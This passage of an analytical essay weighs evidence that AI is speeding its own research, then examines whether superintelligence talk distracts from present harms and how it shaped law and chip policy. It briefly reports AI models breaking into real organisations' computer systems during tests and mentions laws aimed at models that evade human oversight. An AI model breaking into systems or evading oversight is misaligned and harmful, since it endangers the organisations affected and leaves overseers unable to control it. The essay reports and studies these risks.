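With the same computing power, labour would have to increase four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase roughly tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times faster, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which developers took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but thought they had been faster. Today's tools are much better, but nobody has shown that their users judge the speedup more accurately.

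Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research. If it counted for a third of the work in an equation like Cotra's, an eightfold increase in code would multiply a researcher's output by 8^(1/3), or 2. All of Kwa's models gave a multiplier above 2, but Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

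The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still running when METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody thought AI assistants had caused that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's pace of improvement rose by about the same factor in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. The industry as a whole has not sped up twice. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it checked. All three mainly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

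METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025, but attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those models are too few and too recent to rule it out, but they make it less likely.

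Extra chips are another possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45.

Progress goes 1.46 times as fast if labour alone doubles, and twice as fast if labour and computing power both double. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. AI would still be speeding up its own development considerably, but the speedup would depend on a growing supply of chips, as the critics say.

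### Tests of AI as a researcher

METR tested part of AI's research ability by asking models to design new tests of AI. Its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One might expect AI to be a good researcher if it is already multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers, but Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", said he was not surprised by the results.

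These are only two kinds of task, and AI could do poorly on them and still greatly speed up its own development. An assistant that can't choose a good research question can still write the code for a hundred experiments that a person has chosen. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people have to lead the rest, they will eventually limit the pace.

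AI research may be easier to automate than these results suggest, though, because parts of it resemble mathematics. A computer can measure pretraining loss, so an AI looking for a better training method gets a clear score for each attempt. It can't get a similar score for deciding which problem deserves a year's work, or for judging whether a test of AI is any good.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

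People who build AI were already expecting something like this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies and governments would respond, and what risks and rules the researchers foresaw.

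Seventeen of the 25 researchers described much the same path, in which AI first makes programmers faster, then takes over parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. The evidence from late 2026 fits the middle stage best. The researchers disagreed about what would follow the last stage and when, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

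That proportion may not hold for AI research as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops about self-improving AI or through recommendations from earlier participants. People who think a subject is important are more likely to write about it and to accept an interview. Company researchers know more about what their models can do, but they have a financial interest in believing that the models are about to become extraordinary.

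### What would show a self-sustaining loop

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, this could be a one-time gain. If AI takes over only programming, research might speed up once and then stay at the new pace. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can get better many times without getting better at improving itself.

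The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some AI systems improve parts of their own machinery, and gives two examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has improved algorithms used in training its underlying language model. But Klainerman denies that this amounts to a self-sustaining process. He compares such systems to the chemistry of the origin of life, where researchers have made many of the components of a cell but have not got them to keep one another going. The objection is weaker when applied to an AI laboratory, where people can supply the missing parts.

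Anthropic's safety policy has the beginnings of a better test, a threshold for dramatic acceleration that Cotra explains in the essay on Anthropic's speedup. To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other resources. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but the company has said only that it "may imminently" do so. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide up their computing power. These figures would help, but the share of research that AI performs doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress.

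An experiment could separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more chips. A company could randomly assign research teams to use this year's AI or last year's, with the same number of people and chips, and time how long each team takes to find an equally valuable improvement. Any difference would be due to the AI. Giving some teams last year's AI but more chips would show how much the chips matter.

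To detect a loop, the company would have to repeat this with each new generation. Suppose that people alone need eight months to halve the cost of training a model of a given quality. If one generation of AI cuts this to four months, and the next two generations cut the following halvings to three and then two, on the same chips and with the same staff, AI is outrunning the growing difficulty of research. If the times are instead four months, then five, then six, AI has given research a large boost that is wearing off. Both companies would at first report that AI had doubled their pace. (In the growth equation that economists use, the difference is whether r is above 1.)

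### Old predictions and what happened

Some older claims now look wrong. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a takeoff might last only minutes or days once a machine reached human level. AI has since surpassed people at one skill after another over several years, without any sudden jump to superintelligence. This counts against the idea of a sudden takeoff by a single machine, though Bostrom could reply that the takeoff he described hasn't started yet, because AI doesn't contribute more to its own improvement than people do.

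Ceglowski said in 2016 that there was no obvious way to tinker with a trained network except to retrain it on more data. This was far from true. Engineers used reinforcement learning to make o3 much better than GPT-4o with hardly any change in pretraining loss, and they have done the same with later models.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that there were "exactly zero instances" of the process that Good described, and that progress showed no inflection point. He was right that no AI had sustained its own improvement without people, but his evidence that progress was not accelerating was poor. He calculated the curve he labelled as the observed loss from the growth in computing power, using a standard scaling law. The law doesn't contain a break, so the curve couldn't have shown one. He also pointed out that yearly gains on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points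 in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks. The acceleration that followed the first reasoning models had begun about a year before he wrote, and OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster three months after he wrote.

El Louadi also argued that if AI were improving itself, each advance should take less human effort and computing power, but that the companies were spending more. Tadepalli points out, however, that a company with more productive researchers may well want to spend more on their experiments. Rising spending therefore doesn't show that AI contributes nothing.

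Forecasters who expected fast progress have done better, though not perfectly. In January 2026 Cotra's best guess was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of it falling between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new Claude model, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. In November public models were at up to 27 hours, so the original guess looks about right, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Mowshowitz estimates that the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and says it is larger than METR's team had expected.

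### Who changed their minds

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the views of even people who already expected fast progress. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The dispute is about whether the acceleration does compound.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, because he had already made large changes to it. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

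Klainerman had seen AI's recent successes in his own field when he wrote in October 2026, but he still expected major improvements in AI to depend on new ideas from people. He asked what an AI could optimise that would lead it to discover calculus or general relativity. Nobody has a good answer, but *AI 2027* only requires an AI to find better ways of building AI, which may not take a discovery on that scale.

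## Whether talk of superintelligence distracts the public from present harms

If AI is speeding up its own development, people have more reason to talk about superintelligence. Many critics think people already talk about it too much, and argue that stories about machines taking over draw attention away from harm that AI does now, such as making biased decisions or helping people spread fake images.

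### Who makes the charge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic images, but complained that it ignored how AI companies exploit workers, take data and gather power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms is a privilege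 some people don't have.

That June the scientific journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggested that this was about the highest risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be extremely sure that the risk was tiny before dismissing it. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the subject a waste of time. It doesn't settle how an editor or a minister should divide their time between present and future risks, although Price thought that the same people should deal with both.

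Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that superintelligence is possible and might come soon, but they fear that worry about it distracts people from climate change, the jobs that AI may take and the electricity it uses. They compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more sympathy than an endangered mole-rat. In the same way, Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, is a more charismatic threat than climate change. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one danger leaves less for the others.

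These critics distinguish worry based on new evidence from worry prompted by a good film. But they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much.

The British writer M. F. Robbins thinks the public isn't very interested in an AI apocalypse. Robbins noticed friends becoming convinced that an apocalypse was coming and looked for the same mood among the British public, but didn't find it. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) compares the MPs, peers and bishop who recently asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence to the English elite of about 1014, who expected the end of the world while ordinary people were busy surviving the local warlords. If Robbins is right, the story can't be distracting most voters, though it may be distracting politicians.

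### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

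One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content.

The participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated whether AI was likely to cause each outcome or capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely it was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

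The doom headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
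| Whether AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How great their impact would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once, and after they corrected for this, only the February increase was clearly more than chance. Only the fall in May supports the critics. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold, and the fall didn't recur in June. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is very unlikely, but a small one is possible. In June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

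The experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiment measured only the effect of five more items. Participants gave their answers in the same survey in which they read the items, and nobody checked what they thought a month later. They could also rate every danger a ten, whereas a newspaper has to choose which dangers to put on its front page.

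Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, goes further. It cites the experiment and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still calls the question contested. It points out that the story might affect funding, regulators or the choice of experts even if it doesn't change ordinary people's concerns.

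### Whether people run out of worry

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote eighteen campaign messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, people saw four messages and had to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and only people aged 18 to 24 placed it as high as fourth.

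Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to do badly. But each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower its average a lot, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The test also measured what might move people to sign a petition or contact a politician, which isn't quite the same as what worries them. Still, if extinction crowded out people's other concerns, messages about it probably would not have lost so consistently to messages about jobs.

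The coronavirus pandemic provided a fairer test of the "finite pool of worry" outside AI. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites other studies which found that people worried less about the climate during the pandemic, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it. The evidence for a finite pool is therefore mixed, even for a disease serious enough to close schools. A speculative danger would presumably displace other worries less.

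### What the newspapers cover

The critics' claim is more plausible for news coverage, because space and reporters are limited. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that mentioned some harm from AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024, which includes the months when talk of extinction peaked. An article could fall under several categories.

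| Type of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risks, so the press wasn't neglecting jobs in favour of existential risks. But existential risks got almost four times as much coverage as AI's use of energy, water and rare metals. Agar and Vilaça would expect such an uncharismatic problem to get less attention. This doesn't show that coverage of existential risks displaced coverage of the environment, because journalists might have ignored the environmental harms anyway.

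These shares are rough because an AI model sorted the articles, and about 15 percent of the 1,060 decisions the researchers checked were plainly wrong. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team used different categories for six countries and put 20 percent of American articles under AI safety, failures and limitations. That category includes both extinction and everyday faults, such as chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Right-wing outlets wrote more about annihilation and loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote more about AI that doesn't work properly.

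Counting articles by topic can also miss a change of tone. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that warnings took up a much larger share of the coverage after ChatGPT appeared, and that more articles referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what the danger was. Such vague warnings might distract readers more than an article about extinction, which at least names the danger. But nobody has shown that they reduced the number of articles about particular harms, and total coverage of AI was growing fast enough for both kinds to increase.

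Talk of superintelligence also comes and goes. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described the public as having "moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

### Where the money goes

The complaint about money mostly concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Many of them first gave to charities that prevent malaria. Some later adopted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do. Gebru and colleagues blame this "dangerous ideology" for the attention that hypothetical risks receive.

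The movement has shifted towards AI. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for a great deal of work on AI risk as well as on global health. In 2025 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced that it would focus on AGI. But the movement's donors were never the main supporters of research on biased algorithms. If concern about superintelligence has diverted their money from anything, it was probably from global health, as Ceglowski's complaint about malaria and poverty implies. Nobody can tell how much money, if any, was diverted without knowing what the donors would otherwise have done.

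Groups that work on AI's present harms raised more money after the doomsday headlines of 2023 than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. Perhaps these groups would have raised even more without the competition.

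Some critics add that talk of extinction attracts investors to AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened other people at the same time.

### Why the polls can't settle it

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said it is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

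Neither question mentions a machine that redesigns itself, so the answers don't show that the story of runaway AI has frightened the country. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because it threatens their job. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Someone may also fear for human survival because of autonomous weapons or something in the news. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment suggests that frightening headlines have some effect, but we can't work out from a rise of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale how much of the 73 percent they explain.

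Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. It is easy to say yes when a pollster asks whether you are concerned about the end of humanity. Robbins points out that British surveys that first mention the dangers of AI get a strong response, but that AI had not featured until now in the Ipsos Issues Index, where people name the country's problems unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues report similar results from a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Concern about extinction seems to be widespread but weak, so it is unlikely to displace stronger concerns.

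### Inflated belief and fatalism

Critics also argue that the story makes people believe AI is more powerful than it is. Gebru and colleagues argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and to blame the machine for harm its makers caused.

Direct evidence supports part of this. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, doom headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In an earlier test on Americans and Dutch people, described in a *Paper Summary* on communicating existential risk, mass media items also raised awareness of the danger. Surveys cannot settle whether such beliefs are inflated, because that depends on what AI can really do. The claim about trust is harder to support, because a person who thinks AI might kill everyone could easily trust it less.

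The opposite danger is the fatalism that worried Lanier. Gebru and colleagues objected to the pause letter partly because of its language about "adapting" to disruption, as though companies had no choice about what to build. But the letter was meant to make companies stop for six months, so the more than 30,000 people who signed it almost certainly thought something could be done.

The wider public may dismiss the story rather than despair over it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite psychological research in which people reminded of death become defensive and avoid or reject the message. They add that most people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. Extinction did poorly in the message test, which fits this explanation. But the result also fits fatalism, because someone who has given up won't sign a petition either, and the test didn't ask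 people for their reasons.

Judging by internet searches, a present harm did more than a warning of extinction to interest people in controlling AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched for "AI extinction", and almost nobody for "AI regulation", even after prominent scientists and company heads signed a statement on extinction in May 2023. Searches for regulation did not rise until late August 2025, when a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot was widely reported.

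## Whom the story serves and what it has done to law and policy

Even if talk of superintelligence doesn't distract the public, it may give power to the companies that build AI. Critics who make this charge can accept that AI is improving quickly and still object to what company leaders gain by presenting themselves as the only people fit to handle it.

### The political charge

In his essay for the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". He argues that if a godlike machine is inevitable, nobody has to justify building it, and people can only argue about who should be in charge. The companies then appear as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that supposedly requires enormous investment,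 little regulation and few decision-makers. He also argues that people end up debating machine consciousness instead of asking about an algorithm that directs warehouse workers.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, writes about where this vision came from. He thinks that Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil taught Silicon Valley to expect limitless energy, time and resources, and that this expectation lets technologists wish away difficult political problems. The political scientist Henry Farrell, reviewing the book in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026), compares AI's prophets to the alchemists who won over Rudolf II, a Holy Roman Emperor who squandered his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. Farrell thinks rulers still listen to such prophets, and writes that the Biden administration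 bet national security on the idea that AGI "was right around the corner".

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the ideology TESCREAL in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, and the rationalists here are an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members, money and ideas, and that they inherited the aim of perfecting humanity from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that nobody can test an AGI for safety, because nobody can list everything it is supposed to do, and that engineers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

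The argument about testing is good, and it would be just as good if the movements had no connection with eugenics. The label is less useful for predicting what people want governments to do, because it covers both effective altruists who pay for campaigns to slow AI down and transhumanists who want it as soon as possible.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard "AI" as a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. They think that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom advertise the same product, because both describe it as all-powerful, and they advise ridiculing such claims. "Hype" is still a fair word for a lot of AI advertising, but not for machines that have settled famous problems in mathematics.

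### People who lose by warning

Many of the people who warn about superintelligence have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Yudkowsky's institute wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would take away the companies' main business.

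Conitzer wonders whether any company would base its marketing on how much damage its product can do. The objection is a little hasty, since an investor may hear "powerful" and ignore "dangerous". But Conitzer also has the impression that many employees who speak out are entirely sincere.

The sincerity of the people giving the warnings is a good answer to critics who call the warnings a sales pitch, but a weaker one to O'Sullivan, because an honest warning can still help a company that had nothing to do with it. His claim that the shift of attention is "neither accidental nor benign" is stronger than his argument needs. To find out whom the warnings have helped, one has to look at what governments did after hearing them.

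### From warnings to regulation

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The next day the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. But Sunak had met the same three company heads a few days before the statement came out, so his interest probably didn't begin with it.

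The superintelligence story's influence is easier to document in the British government's choice of Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI, now the AI Security Institute. He was appointed two months after his April 2023 *Financial Times* article called for a slower race to "God-like AI". O'Sullivan complains that the body's mandate centres on extreme, hypothetical risks. Some of those risks have become less hypothetical since AI models began breaking into real computer systems.

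At the summit, held that November at Bletchley Park, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", particularly through cyberattacks and biotechnology. The delegates also discussed losing control of AI, but the declaration doesn't mention AI that improves itself.

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model above a certain size and to share the results of their safety tests. *Politico* reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped draft the order and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism. This is documented influence by people who worry about catastrophic AI, but it doesn't show that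 they or the officials who approved the order expected an intelligence explosion.

O'Sullivan points out that the order mentions civil rights and labour but makes its strongest demands of companies with very large models. He is right about the companies, but the White House budget office followed the order in March 2024 with binding rules for federal agencies. Agencies had to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless they assessed and monitored it, including for discrimination. Concern about future models therefore didn't keep present harms out of the policy, although the rules on those harms applied to the government rather than to industry.

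In California, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and that a small, specialised model might be just as harmful. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

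| Measure | Models it covers | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, evasion of human control |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Same size, and more than $100 million to train | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Same size, with most duties falling on companies with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

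None of these measures assumes an intelligence explosion. A model that helps someone make a deadly virus is dangerous even if its successor takes ten years to arrive. SB 53 comes closest to the laboratory version of the story, because it requires large companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including models that evade human oversight. This requirement would matter a great deal if AI were running a company's research, but it also matters if an AI agent merely has access to the company's computers.

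The European Union's AI Act is a small exception. An explanatory passage near its start lists models "training other models" among the risks that regulators should consider, but it doesn't say that this would lead to runaway growth.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These duties, too, make sense for any product that can do serious harm.

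People who feared superintelligence helped put AI safety on the agenda, and some of them worked on the laws. But those laws don't depend on the claim that the critics attack, that AI will suddenly make itself superintelligent. A legislator who became convinced that AI would improve only steadily would have no reason to repeal SB 53.

### From warnings to racing

Warnings about AI can also be used to justify building it faster. If AI is dangerous and somebody will build it anyway, every company and country can argue that it had better be first. Gilman quotes Samuel Marks, who works on AI oversight at Anthropic, as saying that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed and that competition keeps them building it.

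At the event Conitzer attended in October 2026, some people compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement but each party does better by starting it. Others thought the comparison was inaccurate. Some invented figures show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster if your company builds superintelligence and a 15 percent chance if your rival does. If your rival will certainly go ahead, you reduce the danger by getting there first. But suppose that your rival might stop if you do, with probability s, and that nothing bad happens if both of you stop. The danger if you hold back is then

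(1 − s) × 15 percent,

which is below 10 percent whenever s is more than one in three. A company that is sure its rivals are reckless will race, and so give its rivals a reason to be sure of the same thing about it.

The prospect of an intelligence explosion makes this argument much stronger. If AI improves steadily, a country that gets each new model six months late is never more than six months behind. In January 2025 Amodei argued for strict controls on selling chips to China. Since AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The self-improvement loop is an essential premise of his argument, but not of any of the American safety laws.

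The Biden administration first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, citing China's armed forces, weapons programmes and surveillance. Some of the people involved had links to the movement that worries about AI. Jason Matheny, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House until that summer, had been the founding director of a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. But such links don't prove that the story caused the policy, because a government can want to keep powerful chips from a rival's armed forces without expecting AGI.

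Farrell's claim that the administration bet on imminent AGI fits its last years better than its first. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said in a podcast interview in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, and defended the chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission has no power to make policy, but it is the clearest case of an official body adopting the language of the race.

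Under Trump, the controls have since both loosened and tightened. He cancelled a broader Biden rule on chip exports in May 2025, and that December he announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved customers in China. Morrison Foerster reports that a rule in force since November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Trump has no patience with warnings about superintelligence, and commercial interests and rivalry with China explain these changes better than belief in a takeoff does.

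### The turn against "doomers"

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". That same week, the British institute that had begun as Hogarth's taskforce replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and its American counterpart dropped "Safety" in June.

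David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, based part of his case on the critics' argument. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become godlike, but the leading models were all performing at about the same level. Their similar performance was reasonable evidence against the version of the story in which one project takes off alone. But it is not an argument against laws such as SB 53, which apply to dangerous models however many there are.

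In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out smaller competitors. Sacks thinks the company spreads fear to get more regulation, while O'Sullivan thinks the industry's story helps it get less. Both could be right if different companies want different things, but a company's warning about superintelligence can't alone be evidence for both.

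The thresholds in the state laws don't fit Sacks's theory very well. A company that wanted to burden its smaller competitors would not ask for rules that mainly apply to firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

The administration also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The backlash was therefore much stronger in the White House than in Congress or the states.

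### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

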